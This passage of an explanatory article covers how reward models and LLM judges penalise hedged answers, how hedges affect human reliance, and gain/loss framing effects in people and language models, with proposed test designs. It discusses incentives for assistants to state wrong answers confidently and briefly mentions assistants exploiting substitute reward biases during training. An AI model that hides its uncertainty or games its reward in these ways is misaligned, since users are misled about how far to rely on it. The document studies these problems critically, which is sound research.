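A reward model trained on these datasets had a much clearer preference. When Zhou and colleagues had it score replies to questions about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. They also found that GPT and Llama 2 models trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than doubt, while earlier versions of the same models did the reverse.

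*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that these phrases also affected every language-model judge tested, though the effect was generally smaller on more capable judges. In a test of instruction following, the judges also tended to prefer plain wording to added certainty.

### Reward models that prefer plain wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues tested one reward model, DeBERTa, which was the oldest of the five in Fein and colleagues' study of verbosity. Fein and colleagues tested the same five models on hedging in a separate experiment, using multiple-choice questions from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (general knowledge) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks). Each answer came in two versions, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

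Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U the added expression of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model with some ability on the task should give scores in this order:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A correct answer should always beat an incorrect one. Confidence should help a correct answer and hurt an incorrect one.

The Brier score gives the same order if the hedge means "70% sure", with penalties of 0, 0.09, 0.49 and 1 for the four responses. The order changes if the hedge means less than 50% sure. At 30%, for example, the penalty is only 0.09 for a wrong answer but 0.49 for a correct one. However, "I think the answer is" presumably implies more than 50% confidence. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a similar annotation rubric, which gives its lowest grade only to answers that are confident and entirely wrong.

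The table gives simple averages over the four datasets, before and after Fein and colleagues applied a correction to the models. The last column shows how much less often, in percentage points, a model chose the correct answer over an incorrect one when the correct answer had a hedge.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to plain wrong answer (%) | Prefers hedged correct answer to plain wrong answer (%) | Accuracy lost to the hedge (points) |
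|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34 → 46 | 40 → 49 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5 → 60 | 28 → 60 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13 → 64 | 53 → 74 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26 → 70 | 52 → 75 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5 → 60 | 46 → 72 | 27.1 → 0.8 |

Before the correction, all five models usually preferred the unhedged wrong answer to the hedged one. The only exception in an individual dataset was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on PlausibleQA.

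The drop in accuracy caused by hedging the correct answer is stronger evidence of a problem, because it means the reward model scores a wrong answer above a correct one on account of the hedge. On average, accuracy fell by 22.6 points, so the hedge reversed the ranking on at least that share of questions.

A reward model has no answer key, so it might reasonably favour plain wording whenever it identifies an answer as correct. To test this, Fein and colleagues separated the questions that each model got right with plain answers from those it got wrong. Averaged over the datasets, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer on 97% of the questions it got right and 92% of those it got wrong, so this preference depended very little on whether it could answer the question.

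An assistant trained against such a model has little incentive to hedge. Let a be the reward that a correct answer loses when the assistant hedges it, r(C) − r(C+U), and let b be the reward that a wrong answer gains, r(I+U) − r(I). If the assistant has a chance p of being right, hedging earns more on average only when:

(1 − p)b > pa

With the Brier costs above, a is 0.09 and b is 0.51, so an assistant that must choose between certainty and "70% sure" should hedge whenever its chance of being right is below 85%. But if the reward model scores wrong answers higher when they are unhedged, b is negative. If a is still positive, hedging always lowers the expected reward, even when the assistant is guessing.

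The penalty for hedging probably depends on the training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs in which the chosen responses contained more hedges. The correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26 on a separate set of pairs. The chosen responses were also longer and often contained exclamation marks, so the training pairs didn't isolate the effect of hedges.

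### Removing the uncertainty direction

Like the correction for verbosity, the one Fein and colleagues use for hedging removes a direction from a reward model's activations. Here, the direction is the average difference in activations between hedged and plain versions of the same answers. They found the direction using one set of questions and tested the correction on others.

The correction nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy, as the table shows. It also made the preference for plain wording depend more on the model's ability. Skywork-Qwen-8B now preferred the plain version of the correct answer on 68% of the questions it got right and 48% of those it got wrong.

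But the first of these figures had been 97%. The proposed order requires a plain correct answer to score at least as high as a hedged one, and the corrected model broke this rule on about a third of the questions it could answer. The smallest Skywork model may have overshot on MMLU, where its preference for the hedged version of a wrong answer rose from 3% to 83%. It preferred hedged correct answers to plain wrong ones slightly less often (78%), so hedging seems to have mattered more than correctness.

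Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model benchmark, stayed at 70.1% after the correction, but the correction changed which response a model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in these responses on a ten-point scale, without being shown which ones the corrected models preferred. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, and the previously preferred ones averaged 2.40.

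Fein and colleagues also added explicit confidence labels ("confidence: low", "medium" or "high") to correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer "high" on questions it can answer and lower labels on questions it can't. The researchers measured this with a correlation, where 0 means the preferred label is unrelated to whether the model gets the question right.

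Removing the directions associated with the labels raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39. For the two models based on Llama, it lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.10 and from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of each direction avoided these drops, raising the first Llama-based model's correlation to 0.33 and leaving the second's almost unchanged. The directions apparently contain information about correctness as well as a bias towards confidence, so developers have to choose how much to remove for each model separately.

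*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, so correcting one bias can lead an assistant to exploit another during training. A developer who removes the penalty on hedges should therefore check whether the assistant's answers have become longer or more flattering.

### What hedges do to readers

Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI system's answers to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that began with an expression of certainty, and on about the same share of plain ones. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. These readers treated plain answers like confident ones, so dropping a hedge had much the same effect as claiming to be sure.

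Zhou and colleagues then turned this into a game with feedback, in which players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. Players made the right decision 97% of the time when the system hedged only its wrong answers. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and made the right decision only 86% of the time in later rounds, when the wording was reliable again. A third group saw five hedged correct answers instead, and later recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 players, but the result suggests that unwarranted confidence can also affect how people use later answers.

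The hedges in that game usually matched the answers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) placed hedges at random in a larger experiment with 404 people. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most saw responses from a fictional AI search engine that got half of the questions wrong. One group saw responses without hedges. For two other groups, half of the responses began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

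| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy. General hedges had smaller, nonsignificant effects. A direct comparison of the two found a significant difference only in willingness to use the system, so these results don't establish that they affect agreement or accuracy differently.

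The first-person and general hedges may not be true synonyms, though. When asked why the system was unsure, 20.7% of participants in the first-person group cited the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the general group. People in the general group were more likely to think that the question was hard or the evidence conflicting. Two hedges that seem to express equal doubt may therefore convey different information.

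Random hedges helped because half of the system's answers were wrong. Within the first-person group, hedging a right answer lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points, from 92.2% to 89.2%, while hedging a wrong one raised it by 8.4 points, from 43.6% to 52.0%. If readers kept reacting this way, random hedges would stop helping once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. For general hedges, which lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on right answers and raised it by 15.2 on wrong ones, the limit would be about 57%. These are rough estimates, since the analysis was exploratory and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between hedged and unhedged answers within either group.

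When the assistant is always right, hedging has a drawback and no benefit. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used two tasks. In one, participants judged factual claims before and after reading an AI response that was always correct. In the other, they judged opinions. All 304 participants saw responses in three tones and rated their beliefs from 0 to 100.

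Across both tasks, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after highly confident ones. Participants moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of trials with hedged responses and 17.6% with neutral ones. In the factual task, the AI's position was correct, so any movement that hedging prevented would have been towards the truth. Highly confident responses didn't move beliefs more than neutral ones, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that readers already treat plain statements as confident. But a language model wrote the three versions, and this kind of rewriting can change more than the tone.

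*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle experiment to compare well-placed hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI system picked one, then decided whether to accept the system's move. The system had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

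The table shows how often participants accepted right and wrong moves. The last column shows how often they made a good decision, meaning they accepted a right move or didn't accept a wrong one.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message with a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
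| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

Hedges on wrong moves were about as useful as seeing the board, although they covered only about half of the wrong moves. The researchers had to know which moves were wrong to place these hedges. In a more realistic version, they asked the model how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge when it spread the probability over many pieces. This flagged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, a precision of 69%. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, random hedges would have been almost as precise.

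Participants accepted correct moves that received a hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw only the description. Overall, the model's own hedges were not significantly better or worse than the description alone. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges help people only when the hedges accurately target mistakes.

### When a penalty on hedging is fair

*BiasReducer* (2026) lists hedging among the biases of reward models and defines it as a preference about cautious language that is independent of the answer's quality. This definition works well when the evaluator can check the answer. But when nobody can be sure of the answer, stating confidence accurately is part of its quality. A reward model that ignored hedges would score an honest forecast and an overconfident one the same.

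An evaluator who knows that an answer is wrong makes an error by preferring its unhedged version, since the hedge can only make a reader more careful. Preferring an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged correct one is a worse error.

Reward models may make these errors partly because they score each response separately. Zhou and colleagues found that hedged answers are often wrong, so a hedge in a single response is some reason to lower the estimate that it is correct. But when two responses give the same answer and differ only in the hedge, either both are right or both are wrong. A person reading them side by side can notice this, but a reward model can't take it into account because it scores them one at a time.

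If the evaluator knows that the answer is right, it's fair to prefer the unhedged version. The judge that chose assertive answers in nearly every pair of correct ones therefore matched the order Fein and colleagues proposed. It's also fair to penalize an assistant that hedges everything, because readers can't use those hedges to tell good answers from bad ones. Similarly, annotators in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) are asked whether the hedges help the user decide how far to rely on the answer. Their instructions discourage formulaic hedging, and they also receive a description of the user's situation.

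That description matters because the right preference can depend on what the user stands to lose. The answer about the two medicines has a 70% chance of being right. A user who gains 1 if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong is better off by 0.5 on average if a hedge stops them acting. A user who gains or loses 1 should act on anything above 50%, and would miss an average gain of 0.4 by heeding the same hedge. "I'm about 70% sure" serves both users better than "I'm not sure, but", provided they act on the number, because each can compare it with their own threshold.

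Before asking an evaluator to choose between a plain answer and a hedged one, a tester therefore needs to tell them what the user stands to gain and lose, how likely the answer is to be right, and how the user reacts to hedges. For the user who loses 4 and acts only on confident advice, the evaluator should prefer the plain answer when it is 90% likely to be right and the hedged answer when it is 70% likely. An evaluator who prefers the plain answer both times is penalising hedges even when they help the user.

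## Describing the same result as a gain or as a loss

"85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die" give the same odds, whereas adding a hedge to a claim usually changes how likely the claim is said to be. Switching between gain and loss wording therefore comes closer to changing only the description. Psychologists have tested the effects of this switch mainly through attribute framing and risky-choice framing.

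In attribute framing, people evaluate one thing after reading about one of its features in positive or negative terms. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, people rate a new treatment for a rare disease more highly when they read that 85% of patients survive at least five years than when they read that 15% die within five years. In risky-choice framing, people choose between a sure result and a gamble, both described as gains or both as losses. They tend to choose the sure result more often when the options are described as gains.

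A liking for positive words could explain the treatment ratings, but not the choices about gambles. If the word "saved" added 0.8 to the scores of both the sure result and the gamble, the gap between them would stay the same. The wording must also affect how people respond to risk.

### The Asian disease problem

The best-known example is the epidemic problem, usually called the Asian disease problem after its original text. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) told students that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second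 had a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would.

| Wording | Students | Chose the sure programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 155 | 22% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Both programmes save 200 people on average. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors is therefore indifferent between them and, as McKenzie and colleagues note, can choose either one under either wording without being irrational. Since the averages are equal, the experiment also can't measure how many lives people would give up because of the wording.

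Another problem in the same paper does have a wrong answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. The most common combination, which 73% chose, amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses, but only 3% chose it. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all chose the better one. A version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

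### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Tversky and Kahneman explain these findings with prospect theory, in which people judge a result as a gain or a loss from some reference point. The statement that 200 people "will be saved" suggests a comparison with 600 deaths, so the result is a gain of 200 lives. The statement that 400 "will die" suggests a comparison with no deaths, so the same result is a loss of 400.

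Each additional gain or loss also matters less the further it is from the reference point. The difference between gaining $10 and $20, for example, feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120. A simple formula with this property is v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and −(x^0.88) for a loss of x. The exponent is an estimate from Tversky and Kahneman's later work. Multiplying each value by its probability gives:

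Lives saved: 200^0.88 = 105.9 for the sure programme, and 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 for the gamble

Deaths: −(400^0.88) = −194.9 for the sure programme, and −2/3 × 600^0.88 = −185.7 for the gamble

The sure programme has the higher value when the text describes lives saved, and the gamble has the higher value when the text describes deaths. Any exponent between 0 and 1 produces this reversal, while an exponent of 1 would make the two programmes tie under both wordings. Prospect theory also holds that losses weigh more than equal gains, but this does not affect the reversal because it multiplies both loss figures by the same amount.

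The calculation leaves out the theory's further claim that people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should. Tversky and Kahneman think this strengthens both preferences, since it makes a likely gain less attractive and a likely loss less frightening. The theory predicts the direction of the reversal but not the percentages, and more than a fifth of each group chose the option it predicts they would reject.

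Prospect theory conflicts with the outcome-only assumption because the reference point depends on the description. The value of a response becomes v(o(d) − r(d)), where r(d) is the reference point that the description suggests. Two responses with the same outcome can then have different values.

### Do the two versions mean the same thing?

Kühberger found that fully describing the sure programme removes the framing effect, which casts doubt on this explanation. If a missing detail caused the effect, people may not have been reacting to gains and losses as such. But according to its title, a more recent study found the opposite: *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. Completing a description therefore does not reliably remove the effect.

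Mandel suggests that people read the number as a minimum, which would also explain the reversal. If the sure programme saves 200 people or more, it looks better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the sure programme saves 200 or fewer, and the gamble looks better. A person who cared only about how many people survive would then have good reason to switch.

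*Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) describes an experiment in which the usual effect appeared among participants who read the number as "at least" but not among those who read it as "exactly". The effect reversed among the minority who read it as "at most". Mandel's account predicts this pattern, but the experiment didn't assign the readings at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

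Adding the word "exactly" is a more direct test. With the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the sure programme when it saved 200 people and 26% when 400 died. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with only about 38 people per version, the reduction wasn't statistically significant. In *Exactly* (2013), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version and still found a strong framing effect. They also report that among 250 students taught over two years by their colleague Uri, whose materials always include "exactly", 63% chose the sure programme when it saved 200 people and 25% when 400 died. Mandel published a reply disputing the replication.

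Some people probably read the numbers as minimums, but this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, also questions whether such a reading would make the choices rational. Someone writing a redescription pair can remove the ambiguity by adding "exactly". The units matter too, since McKenzie and colleagues note that framing effects on risk change when the text gives a percentage of lives saved instead of a number.

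### What a gain wording is worth to an AI shopper

Tests on AI models differ in where they put the gain or loss wording. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, put it in the options. They added a sentence to the descriptions of two products and asked a language model which one it would recommend to a customer. This is close to a redescription test because the model chooses between two texts, but the texts are product listings rather than AI responses.

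Their method, price-equivalent auditing, measures how much more a product can cost before the model stops favouring it for its wording. The model chooses between two products that start at the same price and have the same star rating, number of ratings and specifications. One has the sentence under test, and the other has an alternative sentence or none. The researchers then raise the price of the product with the tested sentence in steps, up to 26%, and record how often the model still chooses it. Each product gets the sentence equally often and comes first equally often. The model makes 24 choices for each of six pairs of products at each of eight prices, or 1,152 in all.

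Let S(g) be the share of choices that go to the product with the tested sentence when it costs g percent more. The price-equivalent is:

PE = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2

The researchers estimate PE by drawing a straight line between the two tested prices on either side of the crossing. If the log-odds of choosing the product are δ − λg, where δ is the effect of the sentence and λ is the model's sensitivity to price, then PE = δ/λ. The same calculation works for treatments. In test B, five extra recoveries in a hundred raised the log-odds by 0.5, or 0.1 each, so a wording effect of 0.8 is equivalent to eight extra recoveries in a hundred.

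The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on three pairs of sentences that give the same number in different forms.

| Tested claim | Claim on the other product | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it | 1 in 10 buyers returns it | 22.3% | Over 26% |
| Average rating of 4.8 on a five-point scale | Average rating of 9.6 on a ten-point scale | 0.0% | 0.2% |
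| 25% of shoppers chose it | 1 in 4 shoppers chose it | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a $130 pair of headphones, 22.3% is about $29. Buecheler and colleagues interpret the zeros as indifference, but they raised the price of only one version, so a preference for the other version would also have produced a zero.

Choices at equal prices can make a small effect look large. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the headphones that buyers "keep" in 72% of its choices. At equal prices, it also chose headphones with "Only a few left in stock" over headphones with no added sentence 95% of the time, although the low-stock sentence was worth only 1.6% of the price.

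The price-equivalent is a ratio, so it can be large if the model responds weakly to price. Each extra percentage point on the price lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing a product by about 1.1 with no added sentences, but by only about 0.1 with the gain and loss sentences. The 22.3% therefore partly reflects a weaker response to price, not just a strong preference for "keep".

The same problem complicates comparisons between models. The last column of this table shows how often each model chose a product that cost 10% more than an otherwise identical one.

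| Model | Price-equivalent of the gain wording | Chose the pricier identical product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet | 7.6% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.3% | 18% |
| Nova Micro | Over 110% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0% |
| Jev | 0.0% | 0% |

Nova Micro kept choosing the product with the gain wording even when it cost more than twice as much, but it hardly responded to price anyway. Llama 3.3 and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, were sensitive to price and didn't favour the gain wording.

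The keep and return wordings are not quite equivalent, because a buyer who gives the headphones away neither keeps nor returns them. The gain wording also has the larger number, and the researchers tested only this one pair of sentences. A shopper might reasonably wonder why a seller would mention returns, which is a form of information leakage. The percentages are approximate, since the price-equivalents of strong cues moved by up to about eight points when the researchers reworded the request to the model.

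### Wording in the user's question

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, put the gain or loss wording in the question that a model had to answer. They wrote 240 high-stakes scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each described a person considering an action, such as starting a treatment, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. The gain version might give a 60% chance of a favourable outcome, and the loss version a 40% chance of not achieving it. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

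The recommendation changed category between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 cases, or 32.41%. Only 42 of these changes were between "yes" and "no", and the rest involved "uncertain". The recommendation went from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version in 1,301 cases, and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681. These two shifts towards more negative advice account for 92% of the changes, so the net shift in that direction was at least 27 percentage points.

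In a borderline case, a slight increase in perceived risk could turn "uncertain" into "no", so a change of category doesn't have to mean a large change in the model's assessment. The average risk rating was only 0.285 points higher in the loss version.

The size of the numbers may have contributed to the effect. When the chance of success is 20%, the loss version has the larger number (80%), and the risk rating rose by 0.535 points. When the chance of success is 80%, the loss version has the smaller number (20%), and the rating still rose, but by only 0.109 points. The size of the number therefore can't be the whole explanation.

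Zhang and colleagues also measured how often recommendations changed when the same question was repeated, using three of the models and more conversational versions of 32 scenarios. Recommendations differed in 7.12% of comparisons between identical questions and in 34.32% of comparisons between gain and loss questions. Stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure reduced the rate of changes between the gain and loss versions from 34.20% to 6.68%, about as low as for repeated questions. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves and rely on them reduced the rate only to 22.83%.

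This remedy resembles Kühberger's full description. It made the advice more consistent, but not necessarily better. Most of the scenarios don't specify what the person wants, so there is often no correct recommendation.

Three people also rated 140 pairs of the models' answers, without knowing which version of the question had produced each one. They rated answers to the loss version as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and as more directive (3.55 against 3.23). But they rated each answer separately and didn't choose between the two in a pair. The answers could also differ in what they recommended, so the pairs weren't two descriptions of the same recommendation.

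Zhang and colleagues tested the models as advisers, not as judges. If a language-model judge assesses a case in the same way, the user's wording could change which of two responses it prefers, even if neither response changes.

### Giving a model more to read

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, put the gain or loss wording in the options, as in the Asian disease problem. Each of their four scenarios (an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire) had a gain version and a loss version. The safe option always saved a third of what was at risk. Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of cards with details about the two options, such as cost, timing and reliability.

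The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

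Without cards, all six models had a gap in the same direction as people usually do. The gap among Tversky and Kahneman's students was 50 points. The cards narrowed the gap for most models, but GPT-4o mini had a larger gap with four cards than with none.

The gap may have narrowed for reasons other than the models becoming less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. With cards, the models already chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so a push towards safety could raise the figure only under loss wording, which would by itself narrow the gap. The cards also described the outcomes as both gains and losses, which may have narrowed the gap in the same way as stating both probabilities. The prompts with cards had a different format too, which could account for part of the drop between no cards and two.

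For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario with the sentence "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The models may have recognised a famous problem from their training data, or they may have reacted to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test either explanation.

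Another study shows why a tester should try more than the famous problem and record more than the final choice. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a choice between a sure result and a gamble, again with the wording in the options. In the classic version, Jev chose the sure result 100% of the time under gain wording and 97% under loss wording, but loss wording raised the average probability it assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points. In an edited version, Jev chose the sure result every time, but loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points. A tester who recorded only the choices would have missed both changes in probability.

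Chandramouli and Gernand also gave 198 students the original four scenarios. When students had opened no more than one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. There was no clear difference when they had opened more. But the students decided how many cards to open, and the gain scenarios always came first and covered different topics from the loss scenarios. The comparison therefore can't show whether the information made people less sensitive to wording.

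All six models answered without an extended reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and others, which found that gain and loss wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. That finding may not carry over to advice, since GPT-5, which can reason before it answers, changed category in 33.4% of Zhang and colleagues' cases.

### Putting the wording in the responses

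No evaluator in these experiments chose between two AI responses that differed in gain or loss wording. A two-by-two design could test the effect of that wording directly. Suppose a user asks an assistant which programme to adopt in the epidemic. One response recommends the sure programme and the other the gamble. Each can describe its programme in terms of lives saved or deaths, which gives four pairings.

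The table shows how often an evaluator would choose the response that recommends the sure programme under three possibilities. In the first two rows, the evaluator values the programmes equally. The third row uses the percentages for matching wordings from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment and assumes that neither wording has an advantage on average.

| What affects the choice | Both "saved" | Sure "saved", gamble "die" | Sure "die", gamble "saved" | Both "die" |
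|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A bonus of 0.8 for "saved" | 50% | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| A change in attitude to risk | 72% | 46% | 46% | 22% |

Let L₁ to L₄ be the log-odds of choosing the sure programme in the four pairings, from left to right. Two effects can then be separated:

Average bonus for "saved" = (L₂ − L₃) / 2

Effect of the wording on risk = L₁ − L₄

The average bonus is 0.8 in the second row and zero in the third. The effect on risk is zero in the second row and about 2.2 in the third. An experiment with only the two matching pairings would miss the bonus, and one with only the two mixed pairings would miss the effect on risk.

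If each response has a fixed score, L₁ + L₄ must equal L₂ + L₃. A reward model always meets this condition because it scores each response separately. A person or a language-model judge might not, since reading about deaths in one response could change the reference point they use for the other.

The tester should use the same user question in all four pairings, and it should not mention lives saved or deaths, because Zhang and colleagues found that the wording of the question matters too. The responses should say "exactly 200" or "exactly 400", and each response should come first half the time. If each person sees only one pairing, detecting a difference of 15 percentage points between two pairings would take about 175 people per pairing.

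For attribute framing, the four pairings of treatments in test B already form a two-by-two design of this kind.

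## Why an evaluator's ranking changes, and how to tell the causes apart

A change of wording can change an evaluator's choice for at least six reasons, and a developer should respond to them differently. For example, an annotator who took a reasonable hint from the wording may need more information about the treatment, while the answers of an annotator who wasn't reading are of little use.

The table pairs each cause with a change to the test that should isolate it. No single change is conclusive, so the last column gives another explanation for the same result.

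| Cause | Change to the test | Predicted result | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable inference from the wording | Say that a coin toss decided the wording | The preference for one wording disappears | A changed forecast that came from the inference |
| Changed forecast of the outcome | Reveal the outcome | The preference disappears | An inference about something the outcome settles |
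| Incomplete preference | Slightly improve one option | The wording still decides the choice | A liking for the wording |
| No preference at all | Repeat the item unchanged | Answers vary as much as they do after rewording | Inattention |
| Liking for the wording | Charge a price, by giving the preferred wording to a worse option | The evaluator still chooses it, up to some price | An inference that the option is better than it looks |
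| Inattention | Show both versions together and allow revision | The evaluator corrects an answer | A wish to appear consistent |

### Hints and forecasts

If a coin toss decides the wording, the wording doesn't depend on what the writer knows, so an evaluator has no reason to treat it as a hint. The tester reveals the outcome by adding to both responses the same account of what happened to patients, so evaluators no longer have to predict it.

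An evaluator who takes "10 of 100 do not recover" as a warning may expect side effects that neither response mentions. Either of the two changes should remove that expectation. An evaluator may also expect more patients to accept a treatment if they read about its recoveries. This forecast remains reasonable after the coin toss because the patients don't know about the coin. Only revealing the outcome removes it.

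A tester can therefore make the changes one at a time. Suppose evaluators choose "90 of 100 patients recover" over "10 of 100 do not" 69% of the time at first, 62% after hearing about the coin toss, and 55% after also learning the outcome. In log-odds, these shares are 0.80, 0.49 and 0.20. Of the original 0.80, about 0.31 would come from hints, 0.29 from forecasts and 0.20 from something else.

This calculation assumes that evaluators believe what the tester tells them and act on it, which is doubtful. When Ghasemi and colleagues limited the speaker's freedom to choose a description, the framing effect shrank only occasionally, mainly when the same participants saw both descriptions. People may keep drawing an inference after it stops being reasonable, so a preference that survives the coin toss could still have arisen because the evaluator took the wording as a hint. Making the speaker and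 listener competitors has a more reliable effect, but it isn't a neutral substitute for the coin toss because it gives evaluators a new reason to distrust favourable wording.

### Incomplete preferences

A person has an incomplete preference if they neither prefer one option to the other nor value the two exactly equally. Suppose a patient thinks one extra recovery per 100 patients is worth as much as avoiding between two and three cases of severe nausea, and can't be more precise. Treatment A cures 90 patients in 100 and causes severe nausea in 40. Treatment B cures 80 and causes severe nausea in 15. A's ten extra recoveries are worth as much as avoiding 20 to 30 cases of nausea, and B avoids 25, so the patient's values don't rank the treatments.

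If B is improved slightly, so that it causes nausea in 14 patients, a patient who had valued the treatments exactly equally would choose B. The patient with imprecise values still has no ranking, because B's advantage, now 26 cases, remains between 20 and 30. For that patient, B is clearly better only when it causes nausea in fewer than 10 patients. If the wording decides the choice both before and after the slight improvement, the patient was not exactly indifferent.

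A liking for one wording could also survive a slight improvement. To tell this apart from an incomplete preference, the tester needs a pair in which one treatment is better in some respect and worse in none. If two treatments cause the same amount of nausea, even the patient with imprecise values will prefer the one that cures 90 to the one that cures 85. A strong enough liking for the wording could therefore explain a reversal in test B, but an incomplete preference of this kind could not.

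McKenzie and colleagues use incomplete preferences to argue that not every rational person has to satisfy description invariance. The usual argument for invariance assumes that preferences are complete and transitive (they contain no loops). Exact ties are then so rare that a small set of options usually has a single best one. If two descriptions of the options also leak no relevant information, the same option is best under both, so anyone who chooses differently under them must have chosen a worse option at least once.

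Without completeness, that conclusion doesn't follow. The patient could choose A under one description and B under the other without ever choosing a treatment that is worse by their own values. McKenzie and colleagues see no good reason to demand completeness. It would require everyone to have an exact price for a hat, above which they would prefer the money and below which they would prefer the hat.

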